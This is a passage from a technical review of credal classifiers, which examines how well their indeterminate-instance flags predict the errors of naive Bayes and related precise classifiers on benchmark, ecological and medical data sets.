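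[(1 − p) × 0.45 + p × L × 0.60] / [(1 − p) × 0.45 + p × L × 0.30]

where p is the prior probability that the feature is in the model and L is how many times more probable the training data are with the feature than without it. If L is 1,000, an even prior gives a factor of almost 2. The worst prior, with p = 0.00001, gives 1.007, so the feature hardly counts. If L is 10 million, the worst prior gives 1.985. The credal classifier therefore relies on a feature only if the data support it by much more than 100,000 to 1, and it flags instances whose classification depends on features with weaker support.

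Corani and Zaffalon tested this on 31 UCI data sets with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. They cut numerical features into ranges using only the training data, which avoids the leak in the 18-data-set experiment. The credal classifier flagged about 23% of the instances on average, and none on five data sets. On each of the other 26, model averaging was less accurate on the flagged instances. The drop ranged from 11 points on glass and liver-disorders to almost 70 on soybean.

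They report an average accuracy of 86.2% on unflagged instances and 54.7% on flagged ones. The second figure looks like an error, because the 26 accuracies in their table average 56.8%, and dividing their sum by 27 gives 54.7%. On the same 26 data sets, accuracy on unflagged instances averages 85.7%, so the drop is about 29 points instead of 32.

Some of the flagged groups are large enough to leave little doubt that accuracy drops. Of 3,196 chess endgames, the classifier flagged about 550 per round, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 60.5%. Of 1,000 loan applicants in the German credit data, it flagged about 530, and accuracy fell from 87.1% to 61.7%. On segment and yeast, it flagged only one or two instances per round, so the drops there mean little.

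Flagged instances are also not always hard, and a precise classifier can get most of them right. On contact-lenses (24 instances), the credal classifier flagged 78% of instances, and model averaging was right on 86% of those. On labor (57 instances), it flagged 68%, and model averaging was right on 82%. Accuracy did drop on the flagged instances in both data sets, which Corani and Zaffalon see as a justification for the caution on such small data sets.

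All of these models still treat the included features as independent within each class. A one-dependence estimator relaxes this assumption by letting all the other features depend on one chosen feature as well as on the class. With k features, there are k such estimators, and an established method, AODE, averages their probabilities with equal weights. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* describes two ensembles that weight them unequally. One uses Bayesian model averaging, which tends to put most of the weight on the single most probable estimator. The other uses compression weights, which are much more even because they depend on the logarithm of each estimator's probability. The credal version of each ensemble gives every estimator a prior probability of at least 0.01 and otherwise lets the prior vary freely. With ten features, each prior probability ranges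 from about 0.01 to about 0.9.

On 40 data sets, the ensemble based on Bayesian averaging was right on 83% of the unflagged instances and 52% of the flagged ones. Its credal version flagged 6% of all instances. The compression-based ensemble was right on 82% and 47%, and its credal version flagged only 1%. So accuracy still drops on flagged instances under a weaker independence assumption, even in an ensemble that the prior hardly affects.

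A small example shows why the shares of instances flagged differ so much. Suppose two estimators, A and B, are trained on 1,000 cases divided evenly between two classes. The log-likelihood of the training classes is −300 under A and −303 under B. With equal priors, Bayesian averaging gives A about 95% of the weight, because e³ is about 20. If the prior probability of A falls to 0.01, its weight falls to 17%, so an instance on which A and B disagree can easily change class. With compression weights, the same change in the prior moves A's weight only from 50.2% to 49.9%, so only an instance that was almost tied can change class.

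The small number of flags makes the 47% less certain. The credal version of the compression-based ensemble flagged nothing on 18 of the 40 data sets, so at most 22 contribute to the average. Many of those have only a few hundred instances, and flagging 1% of 300 instances gives only three. Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa call the averages a rough indication in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers*, an earlier and shorter account of the same ensemble. They find a large drop on "almost every" data set. The drop is statistically significant across data sets (p < 0.01), but its size on any one of them is uncertain.

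### Is the drop the same for both?

The average drop in accuracy is about the same whether the credal set varies the parameters or the models. The table leaves out the decision diagrams because no accuracies on flagged segments are reported for them.

| Precise classifier | What the credal set varies | Data | Share flagged | Unflagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Parameters | 24 textures | 5% | 94% | 56% |
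| Model averaging over naive Bayes | Models | 31 data sets | 23% | 86% | 57% |
| One-dependence ensemble, Bayesian weights | Models | 40 data sets | 6% | 83% | 52% |
| One-dependence ensemble, compression weights | Models | 40 data sets | 1% | 82% | 47% |

Naive Bayes lost a similar amount of accuracy, about 35 points, in the 18-data-set experiment, where the credal set varied the parameters. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collections share many data sets and 17 of the 40 used for the one-dependence ensembles have only two classes. Accuracy on undecided two-class instances should be near 50%, so a drop of about 30 points would appear there whatever caused the indecision.

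The two sources of doubt do not affect the same instances, however. On glass, the naive credal classifier flagged 48% of the instances in the 18-data-set experiment, while credal model averaging flagged 1.2%. On segment, the shares were 10.7% and 0.1%. Credal model averaging's larger share of training data, nine tenths instead of half, is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. A more likely reason is that there is little doubt about which features matter on glass, but some feature values are too rare for their frequencies to be estimated well. On German credit, credal model averaging flagged more than half of the instances, probably because of the opposite problem. With 1,000 cases the frequencies should be fairly reliable, but many of the 20 features may be only weakly related to the class.

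A credal classifier that varies only the parameters can thus miss instances whose classification depends on the choice of model, and one that varies only the models can miss instances whose classification depends on a rare value. None of these experiments combined the two sets of priors or measured how many instances both classifiers flag.

### Would the flag predict an unrelated classifier's errors?

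These experiments show only that indeterminate instances are hard for the credal classifier's own precise counterpart. In each experiment, the precise classifier belongs to the same family as the credal one, learns from the same features and makes the same assumptions. None of these papers reports a test on an unrelated classifier, though a published one may exist.

The drop in accuracy for the naive credal classifier's precise counterpart is partly built in. The credal classifier flags an instance when another reasonable prior would change the counterpart's answer, and such an answer is unlikely to be very reliable. No such link exists between the naive credal classifier and, for example, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, or a neural network that works on an image's raw pixels.

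Other precise classifiers can be expected to lose accuracy on some of the same instances. Class overlap limits the accuracy of every classifier that uses the same features, and a rare combination of values leaves every learner with few examples. But other flags, such as those caused by the feature problem, come from the particular method. Some may depend on how the researcher cut a numerical feature into ranges, a step that a random forest does not need.

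The two one-dependence ensembles contain the same kind of estimators and ran on the same 40 data sets, yet one credal version flagged six times as many instances as the other. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* states that prior-dependence is not an intrinsic property of an instance, because one credal classifier may flag it while another returns a single class. Since flags differ this much between such similar classifiers, one cannot assume that they apply to a neural network.

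Two of the studies came close to testing this. In the texture experiment, Corani and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a precise classifier that separates classes by drawing boundaries between them. It was right on 92.5% of all images, but they did not report its accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged images. Because only 5% of images were flagged, its accuracy on those could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. The other study compared the compression-based credal classifier with the naive credal classifier, credal model averaging and a credal decision tree on the 40 data sets, using a score that rewards correct single answers most and correct sets of classes less. Measuring the accuracy of each one's precise counterpart on the instances flagged by the others would have taken little extra work.

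Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, measure how much uncertainty a classifier can tolerate before its prediction changes. Earlier measures of this kind required a generative model, which also describes how the features arise. Theirs applies to any classifier that estimates class probabilities directly from the features, as most neural networks do, and they report that it separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The measure uses each classifier's own probabilities, so it doesn't need flags from another classifier, but it also doesn't show whether such flags would work. They also use it to choose a classifier for each instance, which helps only if one classifier gets some instances right that another gets wrong.

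The usual use of credal classifiers relies on the same assumption. Mattei and colleagues describe them as a first stage that accepts the standard method's answer on easy instances and sends the hard ones to a more demanding or expensive technique. This helps only if the second technique does better on the flagged instances. If those instances are hard only for the precise counterpart, the arrangement can work well, but the flags then don't show where the second technique is likely to make mistakes.

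## Does the pattern hold in environmental, ecological and medical data?

The pattern probably holds in these fields, but the evidence is much thinner than for benchmark data. The clearest result comes from a study of marmot burrows in an Alpine valley, where a precise classifier did little better than guessing on the flagged locations. Studies of farmland and of dementia support credal classifiers less directly. Each of the three studies has an author who also developed the classifiers, and none of the later applied studies covered here compared a precise classifier's accuracy on flagged and unflagged instances.

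### Farmland and the weight of the prior

In *Credible classification for environmental problems* (2005), Zaffalon used an agricultural data set to argue that the usual ways of expressing prior ignorance can outweigh the data and produce overconfident predictions. He considered this crucial for environmental problems, where people often have little prior knowledge and may not know the data precisely. The conference paper *Credal Classification for Mining Environmental Data* (2002) had made the same argument.

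An invented example shows how a prior can outweigh the data. Suppose a survey covers 80 healthy fields and 8 diseased ones and records eight features, each divided into ten ranges. On every feature, a new field has a value that occurred in 4 of the 8 diseased fields (50%) and 24 of the 80 healthy ones (30%). Without smoothing, these frequencies favour disease by about 6 to 1, even after accounting for the rarity of diseased fields. Add-one smoothing, however, gives each class ten imaginary cases per feature, which is more than the number of real diseased fields. The frequencies become 5/18 for diseased fields and 25/90 for healthy ones, both 27.8%. The features no longer distinguish the classes, so naive Bayes predicts that the field is healthy because healthy fields are more common.

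| Method | Probability of disease | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 86% | diseased |
| Naive Bayes with add-one smoothing | 10% | healthy |
| Naive credal classifier, s = 1 | 72% to 94% | diseased |

The credal classifier doesn't flag this field because it returns a single class, but naive Bayes returns the other class. The two classifiers rarely disagree like this on benchmark data. If they often did on small environmental data sets, naive Bayes would also make many errors on unflagged instances, and the gap in its accuracy between flagged and unflagged instances would shrink. A prior with too much weight is therefore a separate problem from a prior-dependent instance, and evidence of the first is only indirect evidence that flags mark hard instances.

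Zaffalon concludes that a credal classifier with little information may return a single class less often, but that a user can still trust the single classes it does return. That is too strong as a general rule, since most of the credal classifier's single answers in the texture experiment were wrong under the heaviest noise. The example above is also less secure than its interval suggests. If each value had occurred in three diseased fields instead of four, the raw frequencies would favour a healthy field.

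### Marmots in an Alpine valley

Corani and Mignatti (2014) used credal model averaging to predict whether marmot burrows are present in parts of an Alpine valley. They averaged over logistic regressions that each used a different set of features. They found that Bayesian model averaging over the same regressions performed almost like random guessing on the locations that the credal version flagged as indeterminate.

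They also compared priors that express ignorance with priors that express expert opinion. The choice changes which locations the classifier flags. Suppose the data are 20 times more probable with the slope of the ground in the model than without it. A prior of 0.5 then gives a 95% probability that slope belongs in the model. If the prior can lie anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.99999, this probability ranges from 0.02% to almost 100%, and any prediction that depends on slope gets a flag. If an ecologist puts the prior between 0.6 and 0.9, the range narrows to 97% to 99%, and most of those flags disappear. Losing them is an improvement only if the ecologist is right about slope, which one can check by measuring the precise classifier's accuracy on the locations that lost their flags.

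Accuracy near 50% on flagged instances is harder to interpret for a rare species than for a balanced benchmark. Suppose that burrows occur in 50 of 1,000 locations. Someone who always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time, so a precise classifier with high overall accuracy may have learned very little. An accuracy near 50% on the flagged locations could then arise in two ways. Burrows may be present in about half of them, ten times the usual rate, in which case an ecologist with limited time should visit those locations first. Or burrows may be nearly as rare there as elsewhere, and the classifier predicts them far too often. Always answering "absent" would then be more accurate than the classifier on those locations. The share of flagged locations that have burrows would distinguish these two cases.

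### Dementia and unfinished tests

In *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier*, Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2003) combined the naive credal classifier with the Cognitive Drug Research system, a set of computerised tests of mental abilities that they describe as the most widely used in dementia research. They trained the classifier on a largely incomplete database and reported up to 95% correct predictions. They also reported that it was very effective at telling Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies, which can look similar. In a 2001 conference paper, *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening*, they called this distinction a problem on the frontier of dementia research.

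The 95% is the credal classifier's best percentage of correct predictions, and it does not measure whether naive Bayes is less accurate on the patients the credal classifier flags. The study adds a demanding test of missing data, since the classifier uses sets of distributions for missing values as well as for the prior.

Missing test results are hard to treat as missing at random (MAR). A patient may leave a test unfinished because it is too difficult, and the missing score would then probably have been low. Suppose 20 patients with dementia took a memory test, and 8 scored low, 6 scored high and 6 have no score. Leaving out the blanks, as naive Bayes does, gives a low-score frequency of 8/14, or 57%. If each blank could be either score, the frequency could be anywhere from 8/20 to 14/20, or 40% to 70%.

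The harm done by missing scores depends on the other class. If 10% of healthy people score low, a low score multiplies the odds of dementia by between 4 and 7, and the diagnosis hardly depends on the missing scores. If the alternative is another form of dementia in which 50% of patients score low, the factor lies between 0.8 and 1.4, so a low score could be evidence for either disease. Zaffalon and colleagues report that the missing data did little damage to their predictions, which suggests that their classes differed much more than this second pair. Their data may therefore also have contained few patients on whom a credal classifier and naive Bayes would behave very differently.

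### What small data sets can and cannot show

*Impact on place of death in cancer patients* (Kern, Corani and colleagues, 2020), a later study that Zaffalon also co-wrote, shows what these applied data sets tend to look like. The study used the records of 116 people who died of cancer in southern Switzerland to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, at home or in a nursing home, from information recorded a median of 38 days before death. These three classes had 90, 21 and 5 patients. The records covered such things as age, symptoms, time in hospital, home care and the family's situation. The patient's preference for a place of death was missing for 72 of the 116, and the family's for 66.

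In the study, a precise naive Bayes classifier was about as accurate as the patients' care team, which is a modest standard. The care team predicted 39 deaths at home, but only 21 patients died there, so at least 18 of its predictions were wrong and its accuracy was at most 84%. Predicting "hospital" for every patient would have been right 78% of the time.

The class of five shows why a credal classifier suits such data. Suppose a patient has ten feature values, each of which occurred in 18 of the 90 hospital deaths and 1 of the 5 nursing-home deaths. Each value has a frequency of 20% in both classes, so only the class sizes affect the odds, which are 18 to 1 for hospital. Adding one imaginary nursing-home patient with the same ten values raises each frequency in that class from 1/5 to 2/6. Multiplied across the ten features, these increases change the odds to 11 to 1 for the nursing home.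 The naive credal classifier would return both classes for this patient.

However, the same calculation shows why the flag could predict errors poorly here. Only 4% of these patients died in a nursing home, and a precise classifier that answers "hospital" for a flagged patient like this one would probably be right. This is a mild form of the class problem that de Campos and colleagues describe. With three very unequal classes and more than twenty features, a credal classifier might keep "nursing home" in its output for a large share of patients, most of whom are not hard to classify.

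Missing values raise a related difficulty. Kern and colleagues report that 87% of the patients with unknown preferences died in hospital. If these are the 72 whose own preference was missing, about 63 of them died in hospital, compared with about 27 of the other 44 (61%). A missing preference is therefore informative, perhaps because doctors and families had not yet talked about death. Naive Bayes loses this information and a conservative credal classifier does not recover it, but recording "not assessed" as a separate value would preserve it.

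Because prior knowledge was also weak, Kern and colleagues built a credal network, a model of causes and effects in which experts can give ranges or comparisons instead of exact probabilities. For family caregivers in rural areas, it gave a probability of 35% to 60% for preferring home and 37% to 62% for preferring hospital, and these intervals overlap almost completely. In the circumstances most favourable to a home death, the network gave it a probability of 76% to 83%. Naive Bayes gave 97% for a rural patient with nearly everything in favour of a home death, and 82% for an urban one. The comparison is loose because the conditions differ, but 97% is a high probability to infer from a data set with 21 home deaths.

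The flag is hard to test on data like these because so few instances are flagged. A study needs about 100 flagged instances to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within ten percentage points. At the rate seen in the 18-data-set experiment, the naive credal classifier would flag only about ten of the 116 patients, and the margin of error would be about 30 points. Collecting more records only partly helps, because the share of flagged instances usually shrinks as the training set grows.

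A result on a single data set also depends on how the researcher cuts numerical features into ranges, which value of s they use and whether they treat missing values as missing at random. The last choice alone reversed the drop on the eucalyptus data. Researchers who developed a method can make these choices well because they know it best, but they are also more likely to keep adjusting a study that gives a disappointing result. Their skill or their adjustments could account for a good part of the result on a single data set, though neither matters much across 18 data sets processed in the same way.

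### Applied work since 2020

None of the applied studies since 2020 covered here measured the drop on flagged instances, so they can't show whether it replicates. A study that did measure it may exist. Kern and colleagues used the precise classifier for prediction and the credal network for analysing possible interventions, and their study would not count as independent in any case.

The closest thing to an outside test comes from Ghent University, where a separate group works on imprecise probabilities. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Dynamic Classifier Selection Approach for Hyperspectral Images*, classified land cover in images that record hundreds of narrow bands of light for each pixel. They trained one naive Bayes classifier on each pixel's spectrum and another on the shapes around it. For each prediction, they found the largest s at which the corresponding naive credal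 classifier still returned a single class. A low value means that a small change to the probabilities would reverse the prediction. They cite earlier experiments in which predictions with higher values were correct more often.

Li and colleagues used these values to choose between the two classifiers for each pixel. In one strategy they took the classifier with the higher value. In the other two they found training pixels with similar values and took the classifier that had been right on more of them. On an urban scene, with 10% of the labelled pixels used for training, all three strategies were more accurate than either classifier alone. The best one gained about 3 points over the spectral classifier and 5 over the spatial one. If the values were unrelated to correctness, choosing by the higher one should have given an accuracy between those of the two classifiers. The gain is therefore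 indirect evidence that prior-dependence marks errors in environmental images. It doesn't show how large the drop in accuracy is, since they scored the methods on all test pixels together.

They also replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, a common problem when people label land cover from the air or from old maps. As the share of wrong labels rose, the values of s fell, so a credal classifier with a fixed s would have flagged more pixels. Wrong labels make the classes look alike. In a scene of California farmland with six classes, the largest class made up 36% of the labelled pixels and the smallest 4%. If half the labels move to another class at random, these shares should become about 24% and 12%. The feature frequencies flatten in the same way, which brings more instances close to a tie. Credal sets do not model labelling errors, but the errors still affect them, much as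 noise did in the texture images. Since training and test pixels came from the same scenes, the results may not carry over to a new image.

A method with "credal" in its name may still be unable to give indeterminate predictions. *Credal decision tree based novel ensemble models* (Arabameri, Sadhasivam and colleagues, 2021) maps the risk of gully erosion on a plain in northern Iran, using 293 known gullies and 14 features such as rainfall and distance to roads. Its credal decision trees give every location a single score, which is then sorted into one of five levels of risk from very low to very high. The best ensemble of trees was right on 87% of the test locations, against 78% for a single tree. Because every location gets a single score, none is flagged as indeterminate. The "moderate" level contains locations with a middling score, whether the evidence for that score is strong or weak,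 so it does not flag indeterminacy either. For the single tree, this level covered 4.5% of the area and contained 3 of the 293 gullies.

Other groups have found that uncertainty measures that don't use credal sets also help flag errors in the same kinds of data. In *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), a neural network identifies plant communities. The researchers measured its uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and calculating the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is higher when probability is spread over more classes. Entropy averaged 1.79 on wrong predictions and 1.51 on correct ones. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If entropy is roughly normally distributed in both, a wrong prediction has higher entropy than a correct one about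 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure.

The medical examples are similar. *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* evaluates classifiers for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency departments and intensive care units at several Italian hospitals. Cautious versions of the classifiers, which leave some patients undecided, made fewer errors than the standard versions for almost all models and data sets. They gave an answer for more than half the patients in every case, and for more than 70% in all but three. If the cautious versions otherwise give the same answers as the standard ones, the undecided patients must have been harder to classify than average.

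Figures for dementia allow a rough comparison. The classifier in *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier* separated four forms of dementia and a control group, and it was least accurate on dementia with Lewy bodies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five groups, was 82.3% for all patients and 93.6% for the half on which it was most confident. That implies roughly 71% for the other half, although balanced accuracies don't average exactly. Splitting patients by a precise classifier's own confidence therefore gave a gap of about 23 points, and the less confident half is a far larger group than a credal classifier would normally flag.

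## How many errors does the flag miss, and how many correct predictions does it flag?

On a typical benchmark data set, the flag misses about four fifths of naive Bayes's errors if the credal classifier assumes that values are missing at random (MAR). If the classifier allows for every possible missing value, the flag marks most of the errors but also about half of the correct predictions. In both cases, naive Bayes can still be much less accurate on flagged instances than on unflagged ones, because that comparison ignores how many instances are in each group.

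### The share of errors caught

Write f for the share of instances flagged, e(f) for the error rate of naive Bayes on those instances, and e for its error rate on all instances. Errors on flagged instances then make up f × e(f) of all instances, so

share of errors caught = f × e(f) / e

On the letter data set, naive Bayes is wrong on 27.6% of instances, which is 2,760 errors in a test set of 10,000. The credal classifier flags 840 of the 10,000 letters, and naive Bayes is wrong on 78% of those, or about 655. The flag therefore catches 24% of the errors and misses about 2,105, for which the credal classifier returned a single answer.

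The same calculation works for every data set in Corani and Zaffalon's 2008 experiment. The table shows eight of the 18 data sets, all under the MAR treatment. The last column is the share of naive Bayes's correct predictions that the credal classifier flagged.

| Data set | Classes | Share flagged | Errors among all instances | Errors among flagged instances | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
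|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform | 3 | 1.0% | 18.7% | 50% | 3% | 0.6% |
| spambase | 2 | 0.5% | 10.9% | 69% | 3% | 0.2% |
| yeast | 10 | 8.1% | 43.4% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| pendigits | 10 | 3.7% | 12.8% | 73% | 21% | 1% |
| letter | 26 | 8.4% | 27.6% | 78% | 24% | 3% |
| optdigits | 10 | 4.8% | 8.8% | 53% | 29% | 2% |
| segment | 7 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| glass | 6 | 47.9% | 32.5% | 46% | 68% | 38% |

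On average over the 18 data sets, the flag catches 22% of the errors, and it catches more than half only on segment and glass. If a hospital sent only flagged cases to a doctor, most of the classifier's errors would usually go unchecked.

The size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to the share of errors the flag misses. Pendigits has the largest drop of the 18 data sets, at 63 points, but the flag misses 79% of the errors there. Glass has a drop of only 27 points, and the flag catches two thirds of the errors because it covers almost half of the instances. Flagging 48% of the glass instances at random would catch about 48% of the errors, so the flag did only 1.4 times as well as chance, compared with almost six times on pendigits.

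The flag also can't catch more errors than the number of instances it flags. On spambase, naive Bayes is wrong on 10.9% of the e-mails and the credal classifier flags 0.5% of them, so the flag would catch less than 5% of the errors even if naive Bayes were wrong on every flagged e-mail. The accuracy on flagged e-mails is very uncertain because there are so few, but the flag misses nearly all the errors whatever that accuracy is.

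### Why the share ranges from 3% to 68%

Naive Bayes is wrong on roughly half to three quarters of the flagged instances in most of these data sets, so the share of errors caught depends mainly on how many instances are flagged relative to the total number of errors. More training data reduces the share of instances flagged, but errors from overlapping classes and the false independence assumption remain.

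Antonucci and colleagues' artificial data show the effect of training set size without other differences between data sets. Both results below use ε = 0.25, where ε is the amount by which the set of priors is narrowed. With 25 training cases, the naive credal classifier flagged 9.9% of instances and caught about 34% of the errors. With 100 training cases, it flagged 2.1% and caught about 10%. Naive Bayes was wrong on nearly half of the flagged instances both times, so a study that reported only the accuracy drop would have found almost no difference between the two sizes.

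The number of classes matters because the training cases are divided among them. Moral-García and colleagues list the sizes of many of the same data sets, and the 2008 experiment used half of each for training. The flag caught 68% of the errors on glass, which had about 17 training cases per class, 29% on optdigits (280 per class), 24% on letter (385), 21% on pendigits (550) and 3% on waveform (830). Letter had four times as many training cases as waveform, but less than half as many per class because it has 26 classes. A class is also returned alone only if it dominates every other class, and in letter there are 25 others.

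This ordering is only a tendency. Nursery had about 1,300 cases per class, more than waveform, and the flag caught 6% of its errors. Yeast has ten classes, but the flag caught only 12% of its errors. Naive Bayes is wrong on 43% of yeast instances, far more than doubt about the prior could explain. The flag marked 8% of the instances, so it could have caught at most 19% of those errors.

### Allowing for every missing value

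NCC2, the 2008 version of the naive credal classifier, can catch far more errors if the user drops the assumption that values are missing at random (MAR). It then tests whether class 1 dominates class 2 by filling the gaps in the training data in the way that is worst for class 1, so that every missing value in class 1 differs from the instance's value and every missing value in class 2 matches it. If the instance itself has missing values, the classifier also tries every possible replacement. Class 1 dominates only if it is more probable than class 2 in all these cases and under every prior.

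A small amount of missing data can have a large effect on this test. Suppose two classes have 500 training cases each, 5% of the values are missing, and the instance has a feature value that occurs in half of the recorded cases of both classes. On average, each class then has 237.5 cases with that value and 25 cases where the feature is missing. In the worst completion for class 1, all the missing cases in class 2 have the value and none in class 1 do. The counts become 237.5 and 262.5, which multiplies the odds on class 1 by 0.905. Ten such features multiply the odds by 0.37, and 60 multiply them by 0.0025. With 60 features, the odds on class 1 in the recorded data must therefore exceed about 400 to 1 for it to dominate.

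Corani and Zaffalon tested this treatment on the 18 data sets with both kinds of deletion, at random and from half of each feature's range. The second kind removed about half as many values. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they come from the averages over the data sets.

| | MAR treatment, random deletion | Every missing value allowed, random deletion | Every missing value allowed, deletion from half of each range |
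|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 9% | 67% | 51% |
| Naive Bayes, unflagged | 83% | 92% | 90% |
| Naive Bayes, flagged | 48% | 74% | 71% |
| Classes in a flagged prediction (average of 8.8 possible) | 2.6 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Errors caught | 24% | 89% | 76% |
| Correct predictions flagged | 5% | 62% | 45% |

Accuracy is 18 or 19 points lower on flagged instances, which include most of the errors. But naive Bayes is right on almost three quarters of the flagged instances, and the returned sets are so large that they rule out few classes.

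On some data sets, the classifier flagged far more instances than average. Splice has 60 features, so with 5% of values missing at random, about 95% of its instances lack at least one. The conservative treatment flagged practically all of them, though naive Bayes was right on 95%. On letter, it flagged 87% of the instances and returned an average of 19 of the 26 letters for them. Corani and Zaffalon attribute such cases to strong doubt about the prior (as on glass), many features, and many ranges per feature (about ten on letter). They conjecture that the same conditions make a precise classifier more likely to overfit.

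Some of the excess caution comes from the experiment's design. When values are removed from only half of each range, the missing values must lie in that half, but the classifier isn't given this information and considers the whole range. The experiment also treated missing values in every feature as suspect, while real users can often say that some values are missing for harmless reasons.

On waveform, a data set with three classes and 40 features, Corani and Zaffalon raised the share of values deleted in the affected half of each range from 5% to 15%. The share of instances on which the credal classifier was determinate fell from 54.3% to 1.2%. Naive Bayes was right on all of the unflagged instances and on 81.1% of the flagged ones, which is also its overall accuracy. The flag caught every error, but it covered 98.8% of the data and no longer distinguished hard instances from easy ones.

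Cutting the features from 40 to 14 raised the classifier's determinacy from 1.2% to 10.2% and slightly improved naive Bayes. Declaring half of the remaining features missing at random (MAR) raised determinacy further, to 58.5%. According to SIPTA's *Software for credal classification*, users of the NCC2 software can make this choice for each feature. The flagged share can therefore depend more on what a user assumes about missing values than on how hard the instances are.

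### When the caution is justified

The conservative treatment looks wasteful on these data because the artificial deletions did naive Bayes little harm. Corani and Zaffalon also built a case in which deletions do it a great deal of harm. They used the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with party as the class and three of the 16 votes as features.

About 26% of the members voted no, yes, no and belonged to one party. Another 26% voted yes, no, no and belonged to the other. Corani and Zaffalon erased the first two votes of the no-yes-no group in the training data and of the yes-no-no group in the test data. The altered records in the two datasets then looked the same, with two blanks and a no, but came from members of different parties.

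The conservative classifier was determinate on 55.3% of the test members and flagged the rest. Naive Bayes was right on 99.2% of the determinate members but only 37.1% of the flagged ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. The flag caught about 98% of naive Bayes's errors, along with 23% of its correct predictions. The MAR version returned a single party for every member, so it flagged nothing.

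Cross-validation on the training data estimated the accuracy of naive Bayes at 88.2%, but its accuracy on the test data was 71.4%. For the conservative classifier, the estimate for single answers was 100%, close to its test accuracy of 99.2%. The test data had blanks in a different group from the training data, and checks within the training data cannot detect such a change.

Corani and Zaffalon designed the deletion to make naive Bayes err and used only one data set with three features, so the example can't be used to estimate how often gaps in real data have this effect. It does show that a high rate of flagging can be correct, and that a user may be unable to tell from the training data whether it is.

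### Eucalyptus trees and zero counts

On the eucalyptus data, where values were actually missing, the conservative flag did worse than chance. Corani and Zaffalon used 736 instances in five classes. Allowing for every possible value of the missing data, their credal classifier gave a single class for 65.1% of instances and was right on 60.1% of those. Naive Bayes was right on 62.4% of all instances. If the two agree wherever the credal classifier gives a single class, naive Bayes was right on about 67% of the flagged instances, so the flag covered 35% of the instances but caught only 31% of the errors.

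The gap of about seven points is modest compared with the variation between test folds, which had standard deviations of five to eight points. However, Corani and Zaffalon traced it to missing values for one feature, vigour. On a separate split of the data, they found 35 instances, all without a value for vigour, for which the MAR version returned only the right class and the conservative version returned all five. The table shows how many trees in each class fell into each of the seven ranges of vigour.

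| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| low | 0 | 3 | 24 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| average | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 31 | 14 | 1 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 28 | 57 | 16 |
| best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 23 |

Every class has a zero count in at least one vigour range, and a class with a zero count for the instance's value cannot dominate any other. When vigour is missing, the classifier can use any range, including one where the class under test has a zero count. For "none" it can use range 7, and for each of the other classes it can use range 1. No class can then dominate another, so the classifier returns all five whatever the values of the other seven features. On these 35 instances, the other features strongly favoured "none", and naive Bayes was right every time.

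Missing values make the problem with zero counts worse. With complete data, a zero matters only if the instance has that value, but when the value is missing, one zero anywhere in the class's row is enough. Zeros are common when a feature has many ranges and a class has few cases, so a single missing value can trigger a flag that is unrelated to how hard the instance is.

Corani and Zaffalon fixed the problem by using partial observations, which record that a value lies in a smaller set instead of leaving it blank. They replaced each missing vigour value with "one of ranges 1 to 5". The counts for "none" in those ranges are 24, 10, 14, 1 and 6, so "none" no longer has a zero count and the other features can determine the prediction. The classifier then returned only the correct class for 32 of the 35 instances. For the other three, it returned four classes, including the correct one.

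They don't say what knowledge of the trees would justify ruling out ranges 6 and 7. Ruling out range 7 alone would have removed the only zero for "none". The test therefore shows that partial observations can solve the problem, but not that anyone would have had the information. Their medical example is more realistic. A doctor orders test B only if test A is positive. If A is negative, the doctor knows that the missing B would have fallen within a limited set of harmless values, and could record that set. Most data formats would need to change first, since they allow only an exact value or a blank.

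### The size of the credal set

Enlarging the credal set flags more errors but also more correct predictions. The simplest way to enlarge it is to raise s, the number of imaginary cases. Naive Bayes gave instances A and B from the opening section the same probabilities, although A's rested on much less data. The credal classifier flags A once s reaches about 0.96 and B once s reaches about 6.3, so any s in Walley's range of 1 to 2 flags only A.

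Moral-García and colleagues chose s = 1 over s = 2 partly because it gives more single answers. A user who needs to catch more errors could raise s, but this would also flag instances like B, where training data are less scarce and the flag is less likely to be justified.

Another way to make the credal set smaller is to exclude extreme priors. *Restricting the IDM for classification* (Corani and Benavoli, 2010) proposed two ways to do this when extreme priors make the classifier very indeterminate although naive Bayes is accurate. Antonucci and colleagues used one of them, the ε method. With two classes and ε = 0.05, the share of imaginary cases in each class must lie between 2.5% and 97.5%, rather than between 0% and 100%. A similar limit applies to feature values, so strong evidence from other features can outweigh a zero count.

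Removing flags this way is harmful on some data sets but not on others. The Extreme Prior classifier from Moral-García and colleagues removed most of the original classifier's flags. Their results for each data set allow an estimate of how often it was right on the instances it no longer flagged, assuming it kept the original classifier's single answers.

| Data set | Instances | Classes | Determinacy, original | Determinacy, Extreme Prior | Accuracy on newly settled instances |
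|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anneal | 898 | 6 | 0.3% | 99.2% | 98% |
| dermatology | 366 | 6 | 84.1% | 98.6% | 96% |
| vowel | 990 | 11 | 65.4% | 91.9% | 45% |
| tae | 151 | 3 | 35.5% | 67.0% | 40% |

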